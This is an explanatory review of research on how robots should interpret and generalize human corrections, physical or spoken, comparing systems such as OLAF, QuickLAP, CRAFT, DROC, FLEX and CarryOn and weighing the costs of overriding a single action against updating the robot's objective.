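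The robot had to pack three objects into a small plastic bag, fill a bag with trail mix, and clean sticky sweets off a plate. The people who corrected it had no background in computer science or robotics research. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials for each evaluation. The gains in the table are percentage points above the original policy's success rate, and they vary by task stage.

| Task | Original policy | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, with nobody correcting |
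|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 65% for one item, 20% for two, 0% for three | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Making trail mix | 55% for one ingredient, 35% for two, 20% for three | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 85% for picking up plate and sponge, 60% for cleaning off 12 sweets | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The paper's introduction describes an improvement "from 15% to 50%" with live corrections and from 15 to 45 per cent after retraining. These numbers match the smallest and largest gains in the table. They are not success rates before and after, since the original policy's rate was not 15 per cent at any stage.

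After retraining, the high-level policy began to give corrections of its own, such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp. On the plate and bag tasks, the robot achieved most or all of the gain from live corrections without anyone speaking to it. Even when a person chose the commands, the robot often failed because the low-level policy could not always carry them out. Shi and colleagues conclude that further improvement has to come from that policy. The low-level policy learned small adjustments from demonstrations recorded in advance, so a command outside that set would probably have little useful effect.

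Users could also state preferences, such as wanting more chocolate in the trail mix. If the high-level policy were retrained on such a request, it might give everyone extra chocolate, because its only input is camera images, which don't show who the bag is for. The success rates don't measure this over-generalization across users.

Shi and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, as the high-level policy without training it on robot data. It made mistakes such as commanding the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table. *Hi Robot*, a 2025 system from the company Physical Intelligence, also has two levels, but its high-level policy is a vision-language model trained for the job. Its low-level policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot motions. If the robot is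 clearing a table and the person says "that's not trash", the high-level model changes its next command. Neither network is retrained, so the correction is an override, and the person would have to repeat it the next time the robot clears a table.

### Relabelling the moments before the stop

A robot with a single policy has no separate layer of commands to retrain. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes OLAF, a system that turns the user's sentence into corrected motor actions. The user presses a button to stop the robot and types, for example, "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left."

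1. The software takes the last stretch of motion before the stop, because people usually need one or two seconds to notice a mistake and react.
2. It gives GPT-4 the positions of the arm and the objects as numbers, the user's sentence, and a list of small movements, each along or around one axis.
3. GPT-4 picks the movement that best fits the sentence, and the software adds it to every action in that stretch.
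4. The policy trains on the relabelled recordings together with the original demonstrations.

The policy therefore learns to avoid the mistake, whereas recordings of a person taking over show only how to recover from it. This may also explain why Xu and colleagues got worse results when they trained more heavily on the moments just before a correction, since those moments still contained the robot's original actions.

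Some systems store the spoken correction and consult it in later tasks. Liu and colleagues argue against following stored corrections literally, because "Move to the left" would be wrong in a new scene where the target is on the right. Retraining links the correction to what the cameras saw when the person spoke.

They tested the system on four simulated tasks, using typed corrections from a student with no robotics experience. The comparison robot trained on the same recordings without relabelling. In one version, GPT-4 relabelled the actions without seeing the user's sentence. In the others, it saw a short sentence ("Move closer to the cup") or a more detailed one ("Move toward to the left to grasp the cup").

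| Success rate | No relabelling | Relabelled without the sentence | Short sentence | Detailed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a can | 73.6% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Threading | 53.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Putting a square nut on a rod | 41.0% | 44.0% | 48.7% | 59.0% |
| Coffee machine | 16.0% | 45.3% | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 55.4% | 57.4% | 63.8% |

Detailed sentences raised the average by 17.8 percentage points. GPT-4's description of the task and the fact that someone had stopped the robot accounted for 9.4 of those points without any sentence, and short sentences added only 2 points to that. Much of the information in a spoken correction may therefore lie in its timing, at least when a language model can guess what the robot should have been doing, such as moving its gripper toward a can. That would be less true of preferences, because GPT-4 has no way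 of knowing that a particular person likes their coffee carried low.

In two tasks on a real robot arm, a person also took over physically after stopping the robot. Success rose from 35 to 74 per cent in one task and from 53 to 71 per cent in the other, each over 34 attempts. The robot trained without relabelling had learned to repeat some of its own mistakes. It would still drop an object and then try to recover it.

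OLAF needs the objects' positions as text, although its policy works from images, and someone has to write a description of each task for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues tested it on the tasks it had trained on, so the results don't show whether correcting a robot as it picks up a can also helps it pick up a cup.

### Combining a sentence with a push

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader and colleagues, November 2025) again uses an objective with explicit weights, and it uses the person's sentence to interpret their physical correction. The setting is a simulated self-driving car whose steering wheel a person can turn. The objective has up to six features, including distance from cones, distance from puddles, lane position and speed.

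Suppose the car is heading close to a cone and the person steers away. The car moves further from the cone, but it also leaves the centre of its lane. A robot that learns from the steering alone will change its weights for both cone distance and lane position, as the arm carrying the cup did when a push also twisted its wrist. If the person also says "Stay away from the cone", the robot can tell that they wanted to change only the weight for cone distance.

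For each correction, a language model receives the sentence, the changes in the features, the current weights and a description of the scene. It produces three signals for every feature $i$.

- The attention mask $r_i$ is 1 if the sentence concerns that feature and 0 if it doesn't.
- The proposed shift $\mu_i$ is how much the weight should change, and in which direction.
- The confidence $m_i$, from 0 to 1, is how precisely the sentence specifies the change.

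The mask and the confidence each set a variance:

$$s_i = \alpha\,(r_i + \epsilon), \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{k\,(1-m_i)}{\epsilon' + m_i}$$

$s_i$ is how far the weight may move from its present value, and $\sigma_i^2$ is how unreliable the proposed shift is. The constants $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are small and $k$ sets the scale. (The paper offers the second formula as one possible choice.) If $\delta$ is the change in the weight, its most probable value maximises

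$$\delta\,\Delta\Phi_i - \frac{\delta^2}{2 s_i} - \frac{(\mu_i - \delta)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

The first two terms are the rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, with $\Delta\Phi_i$ again the change in the feature. The third treats the language model's proposal as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\sigma_i^2/s_i + 1}$$

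If the language model has no confidence in its proposal, $\sigma_i^2$ is very large and the rule reduces to the ordinary one with step size $s_i$. With complete confidence, the weight moves by exactly $\mu_i$. If the sentence doesn't concern the feature, $s_i$ is tiny and the weight hardly moves.

In this example with made-up numbers, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $k$ is 1, and both small constants are 0.01. The steering correction raises the distance from the cone by 0.4 and reduces lane-keeping by 0.4. For "Stay away from the cone", the language model marks only the cone, proposes a shift of 0.5 and gives a confidence of 0.9. For "Not like that", suppose it marks both features, proposes no shift and gives a confidence of 0.

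| | Weight on distance from the cone | Weight on lane-keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Steering alone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Steering and "Stay away from the cone" | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Steering and "Not like that" | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the specific sentence, the weight on lane-keeping does not change, so the car will not drift on an empty road later. Saying "Not like that" leaves the steering as ambiguous as saying nothing would. The result in this example depends heavily on the language model, whose proposed shift accounts for 0.41 of the 0.45 increase in the weight on the cone, while the steering accounts for only 0.04. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the proposed shifts and confidences are accurate on average, and they describe calibrating them as an open problem.

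They tested the method on simulated roads with cones, puddles and other cars, using six phrases that ranged from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." The error measure compares the learned weights with the true ones after scaling both sets to the same magnitude, and zero is a perfect match. On the road with a cone and a puddle, learning from steering alone gave an error of 0.59. Using the sentence only to select which weights could change gave 0.30. The full method gave 0.08, though its results varied widely between phrases.

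The physical correction added little in simulation. On the four-lane road, a version that used only the language model's proposals had an error of 0.202, against 0.206 for the full method. That version still benefited somewhat from the steering, because the language model's input showed how the features had changed. The simulated sentences were also all meant to say the same thing about a cone, one of the robot's features.

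Fifteen human participants saw the driving they were supposed to teach, then corrected the car by steering, by speaking, or by both. The combined method had a lower error than speech alone (p = 0.015) and steering alone (p = 0.040), and participants ranked it above both. They found it significantly more understandable than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. The paper also reports that they found it more collaborative (p = 0.048), but the F value and degrees of freedom given for that result correspond to a p-value of about 0.08.

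Abi Nader and colleagues suggest that speech alone did worse with real people because they often said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the robot's features. In these cases the method relies more on the steering. This fallback is sensible, but it brings back the ambiguity of steering corrections, and the person may believe the car understood the words.

Updating weights can also lose part of a correction that the language model has interpreted correctly. One of the paper's examples is "slow down near schools". The robot has a feature for speed but none for schools, so the language model can mark speed and propose a higher penalty on it, but the objective cannot limit that penalty to roads near schools. The car would then drive more slowly on every road.

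## Deciding which later situations a correction applies to

Zhang and colleagues introduce CRAFT with the case mentioned earlier, in which a robot sets a glass beside a laptop near the table's edge and the person says, "Not there." By the next delivery, the laptop has moved to the middle of the table, and the robot has to decide whether the objection still holds. The old spot is now a good place for the glass, but nobody has told the robot that the household wants drinks kept away from the laptop.

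The car that slowed down on every road after someone mentioned schools had no feature for schools. CRAFT's robot can represent both rules that might explain the objection, but choosing between them is hard. If it applies the rejection only to the exact arrangement it saw, it may put the next glass right beside the laptop. If it follows both rules to be safe, it may find nowhere to put the glass.

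### Memory, rules and a fallback

CRAFT keeps the robot's physical skills fixed and learns only which of the available actions the person will accept. Three predictors estimate the probability that each possible action is acceptable.

- The memory predictor compares the current scene with earlier ones, using lists of numbers that a vision network computes from the camera images. For each action it finds the three most similar scenes in which the robot received a verdict on that action, and takes a vote in which closer scenes count more.
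- The rule predictor uses a list of about 1,800 rules that the software generates from a hand-written grammar. They concern an object's colour or kind, its position (such as leftmost or nearest), whether there is free space around a target, whether some cue object is present, and combinations of these. Each rule has a weight, which is the robot's belief that it is the right one.
- The fallback predictor is a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted separately for each action. It can pick up some requirements that no rule on the list expresses. Bobu and colleagues' confidence-scaled update, by contrast, learns less when no known feature explains a push.

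After each verdict, the software updates the rules' weights with Bayes' theorem. It multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted the verdict and by 0.05 if it didn't, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The 0.05 allows for errors, such as the camera misjudging where the laptop is. Before each new job, the software mixes 0.2 per cent of the original weights back in, so that a rule whose weight has fallen almost to zero can recover.

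It then combines the three predictors according to their past success:

$$p(a) = \sum_c \omega_c\, p_c(a), \qquad \omega_c \propto \pi_c \prod_i \tilde p_c(y_i)$$

Here $p_c(a)$ is predictor $c$'s probability that action $a$ is acceptable, and $\tilde p_c(y_i)$ is the probability it gave to an earlier verdict $y_i$ before learning from that verdict. The starting shares $\pi_c$ are 0.6 for the rules and 0.2 each for memory and the fallback.

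If the robot already has a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, the software ignores the mixture and uses memory alone. Zhang and colleagues added this gate because the shares in the mixture reflect success over all jobs, so rules that do well on new scenes can outweigh memory on an exact repeat, even when the robot has misread the scene. In their tests, the software's estimates of object positions had a median error of about 4 centimetres. They call the whole arrangement the scope ladder.

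### One rejection, worked through

Suppose the list contains only three rules, with made-up starting weights. "Not there" fits the laptop rule and the edge rule, so the product for each is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, while the product for "anywhere is fine" is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.59, gives the middle column.

| Rule | Starting weight | After "Not there" | After a question |
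|---|---|---|---|
| Keep drinks away from the laptop | 30% | 48% | 99% |
| Keep drinks away from the edge | 30% | 48% | under 1% |
| Anywhere is fine | 40% | 3% | under 1% |

Once the laptop is in the middle, the robot can choose between the old spot and a spot beside the laptop. The old spot is acceptable under the laptop rule and "anywhere is fine", which together have 52 per cent of the weight. The spot beside the laptop is acceptable under the edge rule and "anywhere is fine", which also have 52 per cent, so the rules alone don't favour either spot.

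Memory and the fallback do separate the two spots, but in the wrong direction. Their only feedback on the old spot is a rejection, so both give it a zero chance of being acceptable. They have no feedback on the spot beside the laptop, and suppose both give it 50 per cent. The rules gave the rejection a probability of 0.59 and the other two gave it 0.5, so the shares move from 60, 20 and 20 per cent to 64, 18 and 18. The mixture then gives the old spot a 33 per cent chance of being acceptable and the spot beside the laptop 51 per cent. A robot acting on these numbers sets the glass down next to the laptop, because nobody has objected to that spot yet.

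If the robot asks, it learns that the old spot is fine and the one beside the laptop isn't. The laptop rule predicted both verdicts, so its weight becomes proportional to 0.483 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.436, while the edge rule's becomes proportional to 0.483 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.001. Memory predicted another rejection at the old spot, so its share of the mixture falls to about 1 per cent, and the rules' share rises to 91.

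### Gains over memory alone

In the main tests, the robot handled a stream of 40 jobs at each simulated site. For each of the first four, it received a verdict on every possible action. For the other 36, it received a verdict only on the action it completed, scoring 1 if the action was acceptable and −1 if it was not. It scored 0 if it did nothing or the movement failed. The robot did nothing if its best action had less than a 50 per cent chance of being acceptable.

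Some versions could also ask up to three questions per stream, each of which lowered the score by 0.5. They asked when the best action had between a 25 and 75 per cent chance of being acceptable. At 75 per cent, acting without asking scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, and asking first and then doing something acceptable scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two options therefore score the same at the upper limit, if the scene offers an acceptable action and the robot learns nothing useful for later jobs.

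Zhang and colleagues fixed their method and analysis plan before generating the 150 sites for the main study. For each site, they also removed the true rule's whole family from the robot's list, so the correct rule was never available to the robot. The table gives the average score per job.

| Version | New scenes | Scenes that often repeat | Wrong actions per 100 jobs (new / repeating) |
|---|---|---|---|
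| Memory alone | 0.490 | 0.597 | 15.1 / 9.4 |
| Scope ladder | 0.564 | 0.650 | 12.4 / 6.9 |
| Memory alone, with questions | 0.532 | 0.651 | 13.0 / 7.1 |
| Scope ladder, with questions | 0.583 | 0.681 | 11.1 / 5.2 |
| Robot that knows the true rule | 0.864 | 0.853 | – |

On new scenes without questions, the ladder led by 0.074 points per job (95 per cent interval 0.042 to 0.108). This lead was consistent but modest. Over 36 jobs it adds up to 2.7 points, slightly more than the gain from turning one wrong action into a right one. The ladder also asked fewer questions on new scenes, 1.65 per stream against 2.79 for memory.

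In a separate study of the components, the rules and the fallback without memory beat memory alone by 0.059 on new scenes, but lost to it by 0.033 on streams where about 62 per cent of jobs repeated a scene. Adding memory to the mixture brought it level with memory alone, and only the gate put the ladder ahead, at 0.699 against 0.653. So the robot did best when it applied a verdict narrowly in scenes it had already seen and more widely elsewhere.

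All these versions performed much worse than the robot that knew the rule. When the researchers gave the rule learner the true positions and colours instead of the camera's estimates, its score on new scenes rose from 0.551 to 0.682, so errors in reading the scene caused much of the gap. They attribute the rest to the sparse feedback and the missing rules.

The same program generated the hidden rules and the verdicts, and the robot's list covered the same five families of rule, with one removed for each site. On rules written separately in forms the list could not express, the ladder outperformed memory by only 0.022 (0.002 to 0.044). The simulation did not physically carry out the actions in these studies, and the simulated person never gave a wrong verdict.

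### Corrections that state the rule

The glass is a hard case partly because "Not there" gives no reason. Appelgren and Lascarides studied corrections that do, in *Interactive Task Learning via Embodied Corrective Feedback* (2020). Their simulated agent builds towers of coloured blocks without knowing the rules the towers must follow. When it breaks a rule, the teacher says something like "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks." This correction states the rule, and therefore which situations it applies to. But the agent starts without knowing what the colour words mean, so it can't tell at first which blocks the rule covers.

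The agent learns both together by assuming that the correction makes sense as a reply to what it has just done. If it has just put one block on another and hears that sentence, the simplest explanation is that the upper block is red and the lower one isn't blue. The agent then has one example of red and a rule for later towers. In a 2021 paper, *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, the same researchers made the teacher unreliable, and the agent still learned the task. CRAFT's 0.05 similarly prevents one mistaken verdict from eliminating the right rule, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only with correct verdicts.

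*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, a system that uses GPT-4 to interpret corrections given in ordinary speech to a robot handling real objects. GPT-4 decides whether a correction concerns the plan or the movement. If the robot reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still shut and the person says "You should open the drawer first", the robot replans. If the person says "Move a little bit to the right", it adjusts the grasp. Afterwards, GPT-4 stores anything from the exchange that could be useful in later tasks. From the scissors task, it might store the fact that the robot can hold only one thing at a time, the position of the grasp and the distance to pull the drawer.

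In DROC, the type of knowledge gained from a correction determines which later tasks it applies to. The robot's physical limits and the user's preferences can apply to any task. For other knowledge, GPT-4 first selects earlier tasks with a similar meaning, and the software then compares pictures of the objects and retrieves the knowledge from the closest match. The pictures matter because "open the drawer" could refer to a drawer with a knob or one with a horizontal handle, and the two need different grasps. DROC also interprets "forward" relative to the object and "a little" relative to its size, which partly answers Liu and colleagues' objection that a stored "move to the left" would be wrong in a scene with a different layout.

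Zha and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm by counting the corrections people had to give on a new task after teaching the arm a related one. They compared DROC with a version that reused whole saved plans.

| What the correction was about | DROC | Reusing saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is feasible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| The state of the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

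These averages come from three trials of each of seven task pairs. For corrections to movement, three of the authors acted as users, and they made fewer corrections each time they repeated a task with different objects or positions.

The researchers chose each pair of tasks so that the lesson from one applied to the other. For instance, someone who wanted the scissors in the white drawer would want other stationery there when the robot cleaned the table. The counts therefore measure under-generalization, and the robot had little opportunity to over-generalize. In one pair, the robot learned that the white shelf was full while putting away a book, and reused that lesson for a DVD. The tests didn't check whether it would stop applying the lesson after someone cleared the shelf. One movement test came closer to measuring over-generalization, because the robot had to hang up cups, some upright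 and some upside down, and use the right stored knowledge although the cups' colours were misleading. It needed to compare pictures to do this well.

### Letting a language model widen a feature

A language model can also determine how widely a correction applies by changing the robot's features. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can add, broaden, or remove features after each spoken correction. For example, if the robot has a feature for the distance to a wooden bowl and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model adds a feature for the distance to the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes the bowl feature. It also writes the code that computes the new feature. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

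To widen a feature, the language model chooses from properties that the scene description lists for each object. The laptop's properties are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". Choosing "electronic" protects the phone, whereas choosing "rectangular" would make the robot move the coffee around a box of tissues. The prompt instructs the model to use only properties connected to the reason for the correction. If the designer hasn't listed the relevant property, the model can't choose it.

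The researchers tested the three edits separately in 105 trials on a grid of squares with objects to avoid. The language model got 9 of the trials wrong when adding, 6 when widening and 4 when removing. A widening error could be widening needlessly, failing to widen, or picking the wrong property, and the paper doesn't give a count for each. In a scenario that required only widening, FLEX scored 0.91, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A system that could only add features scored 0.59, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored 0.72.

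Twelve people then typed five corrections in a row to each of three systems controlling a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only system on understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and on avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the third system, which starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones, only on understanding (p = 0.031).

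The researchers assigned only preferences that most people share. Coffee had to stay away from electronics, a lit candle away from things that burn, and a bowling ball away from things that break. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. If the laptop is on loan and the owner doesn't care about the old phone next to it, extending the rule to electronics over-generalizes, and a language model can't infer this from the sentence. CRAFT's robot could learn it from later verdicts, since a rule that wrongly excluded the phone's side of the table would lose weight.

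### Lasting preferences and passing wishes

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer from a person's words how long their correction should last. A planner decides what to do, using notes about each user and the contents of each place, and a fixed VLA carries out the movements.

After each job, a language model reviews the conversation and writes down only facts that will still be true in future sessions. Its instructions list "always cook 2 eggs from now on" as something to store, and "I don't want meat today" and "no salt this time" as things to leave out. In one example, a user named Bob says he takes his charger everywhere, even to the gym, and has to leave by five today. The system stores only the charger habit. If someone later contradicts a stored preference, the new one replaces it.

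CarryOn's headline results come from parts of the system other than the durability rule. A filter that stops the arm before it hits something cut the share of simulated runs with a safety violation from 52.6 to 6.1 per cent. Routines for picking up a dropped object raised the success rate after the robot lost its grip from 13 to 80 per cent.

In the closest test, a user mentioned a dietary preference in a conversation that also contained unrelated remarks. The researchers then restarted the program, and the user asked only for a sandwich. The planner chose all 24 steps correctly. After the user had changed the preference in another conversation, it chose 20 of 24 correctly. The system can therefore keep a preference and usually replace it. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often it stored a passing wish as permanent, or discarded a lasting preference because the person phrased it casually,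 which are the errors the rule is meant to prevent.

They also tested whether the planner kept one person's habits out of another's plans. With two users' profiles stored, 16 of the 18 items or steps it chose for one user were right. The paper does not report whether the other two came from the wrong profile. The planner receives everyone's notes with every request and relies only on its instructions to apply those of the person asking.

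*RLVF* (Stephan et al., 2024) found that putting feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in a language model's prompt also changed its answers to unrelated requests. The paper's alternative was to have a language model generate examples where the feedback applies and examples where it doesn't, then train the model to follow the feedback where it applies and keep its original behaviour elsewhere. The trained model followed the feedback about as well as the prompted one and over-generalized about 30 per cent less. Newer models may handle a long prompt better, but a robot that always has its users' preferences in its prompt could make the same mistake.

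### The ladder against language-model agents

Zhang and colleagues compared their ladder with three agents built on language models. In a physics simulation, a robot viewed three or four coloured blocks and cups through its camera and had to push the one that met a hidden requirement, such as "the leftmost", into a clear zone. There were six streams of 20 scored jobs each, and in three of the streams the requirement changed without warning. The ladder used a shorter list of 271 rules in this test.

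One agent had access to earlier examples and editable notes. The other two were adaptations of DROC and CarryOn. All three used gpt-6.1-sol and had 60 seconds for each decision. The CarryOn comparison used new scenes, so the ladder appears twice.

| Method | Accepted jobs (of 120) | Wrong actions started | Questions | Timeouts | Accepted after a change (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 96 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
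| Agent with examples and notes | 94 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 23 |
| DROC adaptation | 93 | 13 | 12 | 0 | 19 |
| Ladder, new scenes | 96 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| CarryOn adaptation, new scenes | 90 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 22 |

The ladder completed slightly more jobs and asked fewer questions, but two of the three agents made fewer wrong moves. Timeouts could explain the whole difference in completed jobs between the ladder and those two agents, so the results don't show that the ladder learned the requirements better. It was faster, taking 11 minutes for its 120 jobs in the first comparison, against 72 for the agent with notes. The ladder's overall score was better than that agent's only if the penalty for each question was more than 0.4 of an accepted job.

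The adapted systems also lost some of the information they were designed to use, because DROC and CarryOn learn from sentences and here they received yes-or-no verdicts. "Not there" contains no phrase like "from now on" for CarryOn's durability rule to act on. The researchers ran the DROC adaptation later than the methods reported alongside it, on scenes they had already used. They present all these results as descriptive because each comparison has only six streams.

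### When the requirement changes

After a requirement changed, the ladder started nine wrong actions in 30 jobs in each comparison. The agent with notes started four, and the CarryOn adaptation started five. Some of the old and new requirements allowed the same action, so an accepted job doesn't prove that a method had worked out the new requirement.

In an earlier demonstration of this problem, a simulated arm had to put a bowl on a white plate for six jobs and then, without notice, on a blue one. It completed five of the first six jobs, all with the correct plate. After the change, it put the bowl on the white plate three more times and failed to find the bowl in the remaining jobs. It asked one question on the first job but none after the change, because it asked only when its confidence was below 75 per cent, and its confidence in the white plate fell only to about 84 per cent.

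A hand calculation with the update rule reproduces this slowness. Suppose the rule "use the blue plate" began with one part in 1,800 of the total weight. While white placements keep succeeding, its weight falls to about one part in 900,000, the 0.2 per cent of its starting weight that the software mixes back before each job. Each rejected white placement multiplies its odds against the white-plate rule by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. Four rejections raise the odds by a factor of about 130,000 and five by about 2.5 million, so the blue-plate rule needs five to overtake the white-plate rule. Other rules that exclude the white plate also gain weight, so the robot could stop using that plate sooner, but three rejections weren't enough in the demonstration.

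Memory adds to the delay when scenes repeat, because the gate gives priority to verdicts from before the change. On repeated scenes in the 150-site study, the ladder without questions scored 0.298 per job after a change, slightly below memory alone at 0.317. On entirely new scenes, where the ladder had no outdated verdicts to reuse, the ladder with questions scored 0.167 higher than memory with questions.

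Zhang and colleagues tried deleting outdated memories. When the person rejects an action, the software removes earlier approvals of that action in scenes with the same objects and positions. After the requirement changed, this raised the score from 0.351 to 0.378, while a robot that knew the new rule would have scored 0.883. A version that learned only from recent verdicts did no better on new scenes after a change and slightly worse when the requirement stayed the same. Asking a question after each error didn't help.

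## Comparing the costs of over- and under-generalizing

CRAFT's robot kept using the white plate after the person had switched to the blue one. If it had applied each verdict to only one job, it would have had nothing to unlearn, but the person would have had to point out the right plate every time. The designer has to choose whether a robot overrides its current action or updates its objective by default when it can't tell how broadly a correction applies.

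### Arguments for overriding by default

The simplest argument for changing only the current action is that the person asked for nothing more. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest, a thermostat that builds a heating and cooling schedule from the adjustments people make. One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and the thermostat added the lower temperature to its schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. He had been pleased with the device six months earlier but was now thinking of removing it.

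But a person who doesn't ask for a lasting change hasn't necessarily asked for a temporary one. The argument is strongest when the person explicitly limits the correction. *TellOnce* (2026), on coding agents, separates "be detailed this time" from "from now on, be more detailed", much as CarryOn does for a home robot.

The evidence is weak for a second argument, that a robot that only overrides stays predictable because it will carry tomorrow's coffee exactly as it carried today's. The people who corrected Bajcsy and colleagues' arm found it about as easy to anticipate when it learned as when it sprang back. People seem to be annoyed by changes they can't trace to anything they did. In early trials described in Nest's *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), users were unhappy when the thermostat chose a temperature they had never set. It is easier to explain why a robot carries a cup low the day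 after someone pressed it down.

The contact may also have been accidental, but this argument hardly applies to spoken corrections, or to someone who grips the robot's arm and steers it for two seconds.

The last argument, that several people may share the robot, is harder to answer. One man in Yang and Newman's study programmed his thermostat by hand because he didn't want it to learn from his family, who in his view set the temperature needlessly high or low. When one person's correction changes what another person gets, the second person suffers from the mistake and may not know what caused it. Storing preferences separately for each user helps with coffee, but not with room temperature or how close the arm passes to a shared table.

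### Arguments for updating by default

People who favour updating infer, as Losey and colleagues do, that the person intervened because the robot's plan was wrong. We can check this against the study of the shape-sorting arm by Wang and colleagues. Their published rates imply that about 23 per cent of the corrections to the competent robot were unnecessary, and under 1 per cent of those to the incompetent one. If the paper swapped its labels, as its other figures suggest, the shares are about 6 and 3 per cent. On either reading, more than three quarters of the corrections responded to a real mistake.

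But a robot's plan can be wrong even when its objective is right, as with the robot that was taking a computer apart. The thermostat's schedule suited the household except during the week of the daughter's visit.

The other argument for updating is that without it the person has to repeat the correction. Nest, the thermostat manufacturer, ran a six-week trial in which it told all participants they were getting a new learning algorithm but gave half of them the old one. People with the new algorithm, which followed their adjustments more closely, changed the temperature 30.7 times on average, compared with 33.3 for the others, and edited the schedule 1.2 times, compared with 1.7. These figures come from Nest itself, which did not report the number of participants or a significance test. Both algorithms learned, so the trial compared a better update with a worse one and had no group whose thermostat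 applied overrides without learning from them.

Counting repeated corrections can also make overriding look better than it is, because people may stop making them. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), 19 people used a conversational companion over several days. Nine said that their corrections didn't persist or that they had eventually given up correcting it, while six said that it had incorporated their feedback. If the person with the coffee stops pushing, the cup stays high. A robot that treats the absence of pushes as approval, as Nest's newer algorithm does with an untouched dial, would then become more confident in the path the person dislikes.

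### What people expect a correction to do

People readily believe that a robot is learning from them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In several of them the robot's knowledge never changed, but scripted gaze and responsive movement were enough to make people think it did. They exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to help it. An arm that yields smoothly to a push could give the same impression, and the person would be disappointed when the robot later behaved as before. But the people in these studies had come to teach. Someone who moves the arm aside to reach the salt has no reason to expect it to remember.

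The thermostat study is closer to everyday corrections, and its participants complained both that changes lasted too long and that they didn't last long enough. The man with the visiting daughter wanted the device to forget his change. Another participant called it arrogant because it wouldn't hold the temperature he had chosen for the evening: "Don't turn it back to something else." Both complaints are consistent with expecting a change to last as long as the situation that prompted it.

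Yang and Newman list nine participants who found that the thermostat remembered their settings well enough and eight who found that it learned badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours, so most of their adjustments reflected their routine. The sample probably leans towards people who want devices to learn, since 18 of the 19 main users were men, most of them technically skilled, who had paid several times the price of an ordinary thermostat.

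### A cost comparison

The following illustration uses invented numbers and does not come from any of the studies. Let $p$ be the chance that a correction expresses a lasting preference, and $n$ the number of later occasions when it would matter. Let $r$ be the cost of repeating the correction once, $w$ the cost of one wrong generalization, and $u$ the cost of undoing it.

| | The preference is lasting (chance $p$) | The wish was passing (chance $1-p$) |
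|---|---|---|
| Override | $n \cdot r$ | 0 |
| Update | 0 | $w + u$ |

Updating has the lower expected cost when

$$p \cdot n \cdot r > (1-p)(w+u)$$

The unit here is one push, so $r = 1$. Suppose that $p$ is 0.3, and that a wrong update annoys a flatmate as much as three pushes would ($w = 3$) and takes one push to reverse ($u = 1$). With ten more coffees to come, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 from overriding and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from updating, so updating is slightly better. With three more coffees to come, the expected loss from overriding falls to 0.9 and the loss from updating is still 2.8, so overriding is better. If the wrong update would drag a shopping bag through the plates, $w$ might be 30. The expected loss from updating is then 0.7 × 31 = 21.7, so overriding is much better even with ten coffees to come.

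Nobody installing a robot will know $p$ exactly, but they can work out the value above which generalizing is the better choice, which is $p = (w+u)/(nr+w+u)$. For ten coffees, that is 29 per cent in the example of the annoyed flatmate and 76 per cent in the example of the broken plates. One robot could therefore have different defaults for different features. Wrongly generalizing a push that makes the robot slower or more careful does little harm, but wrongly generalizing one that brings it closer to a person may do more.

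### When a question is worth its cost

If the robot asks "Should I always carry it this low?" and gets a reliable answer, it avoids both kinds of mistake. Asking is then worth up to the loss under the better default, which is 2.8 pushes in the first case, 0.9 with only three coffees to come, and 3 with the broken plates. Raising $w$ tenfold barely increases the value of asking, because overriding already avoids breaking the plates.

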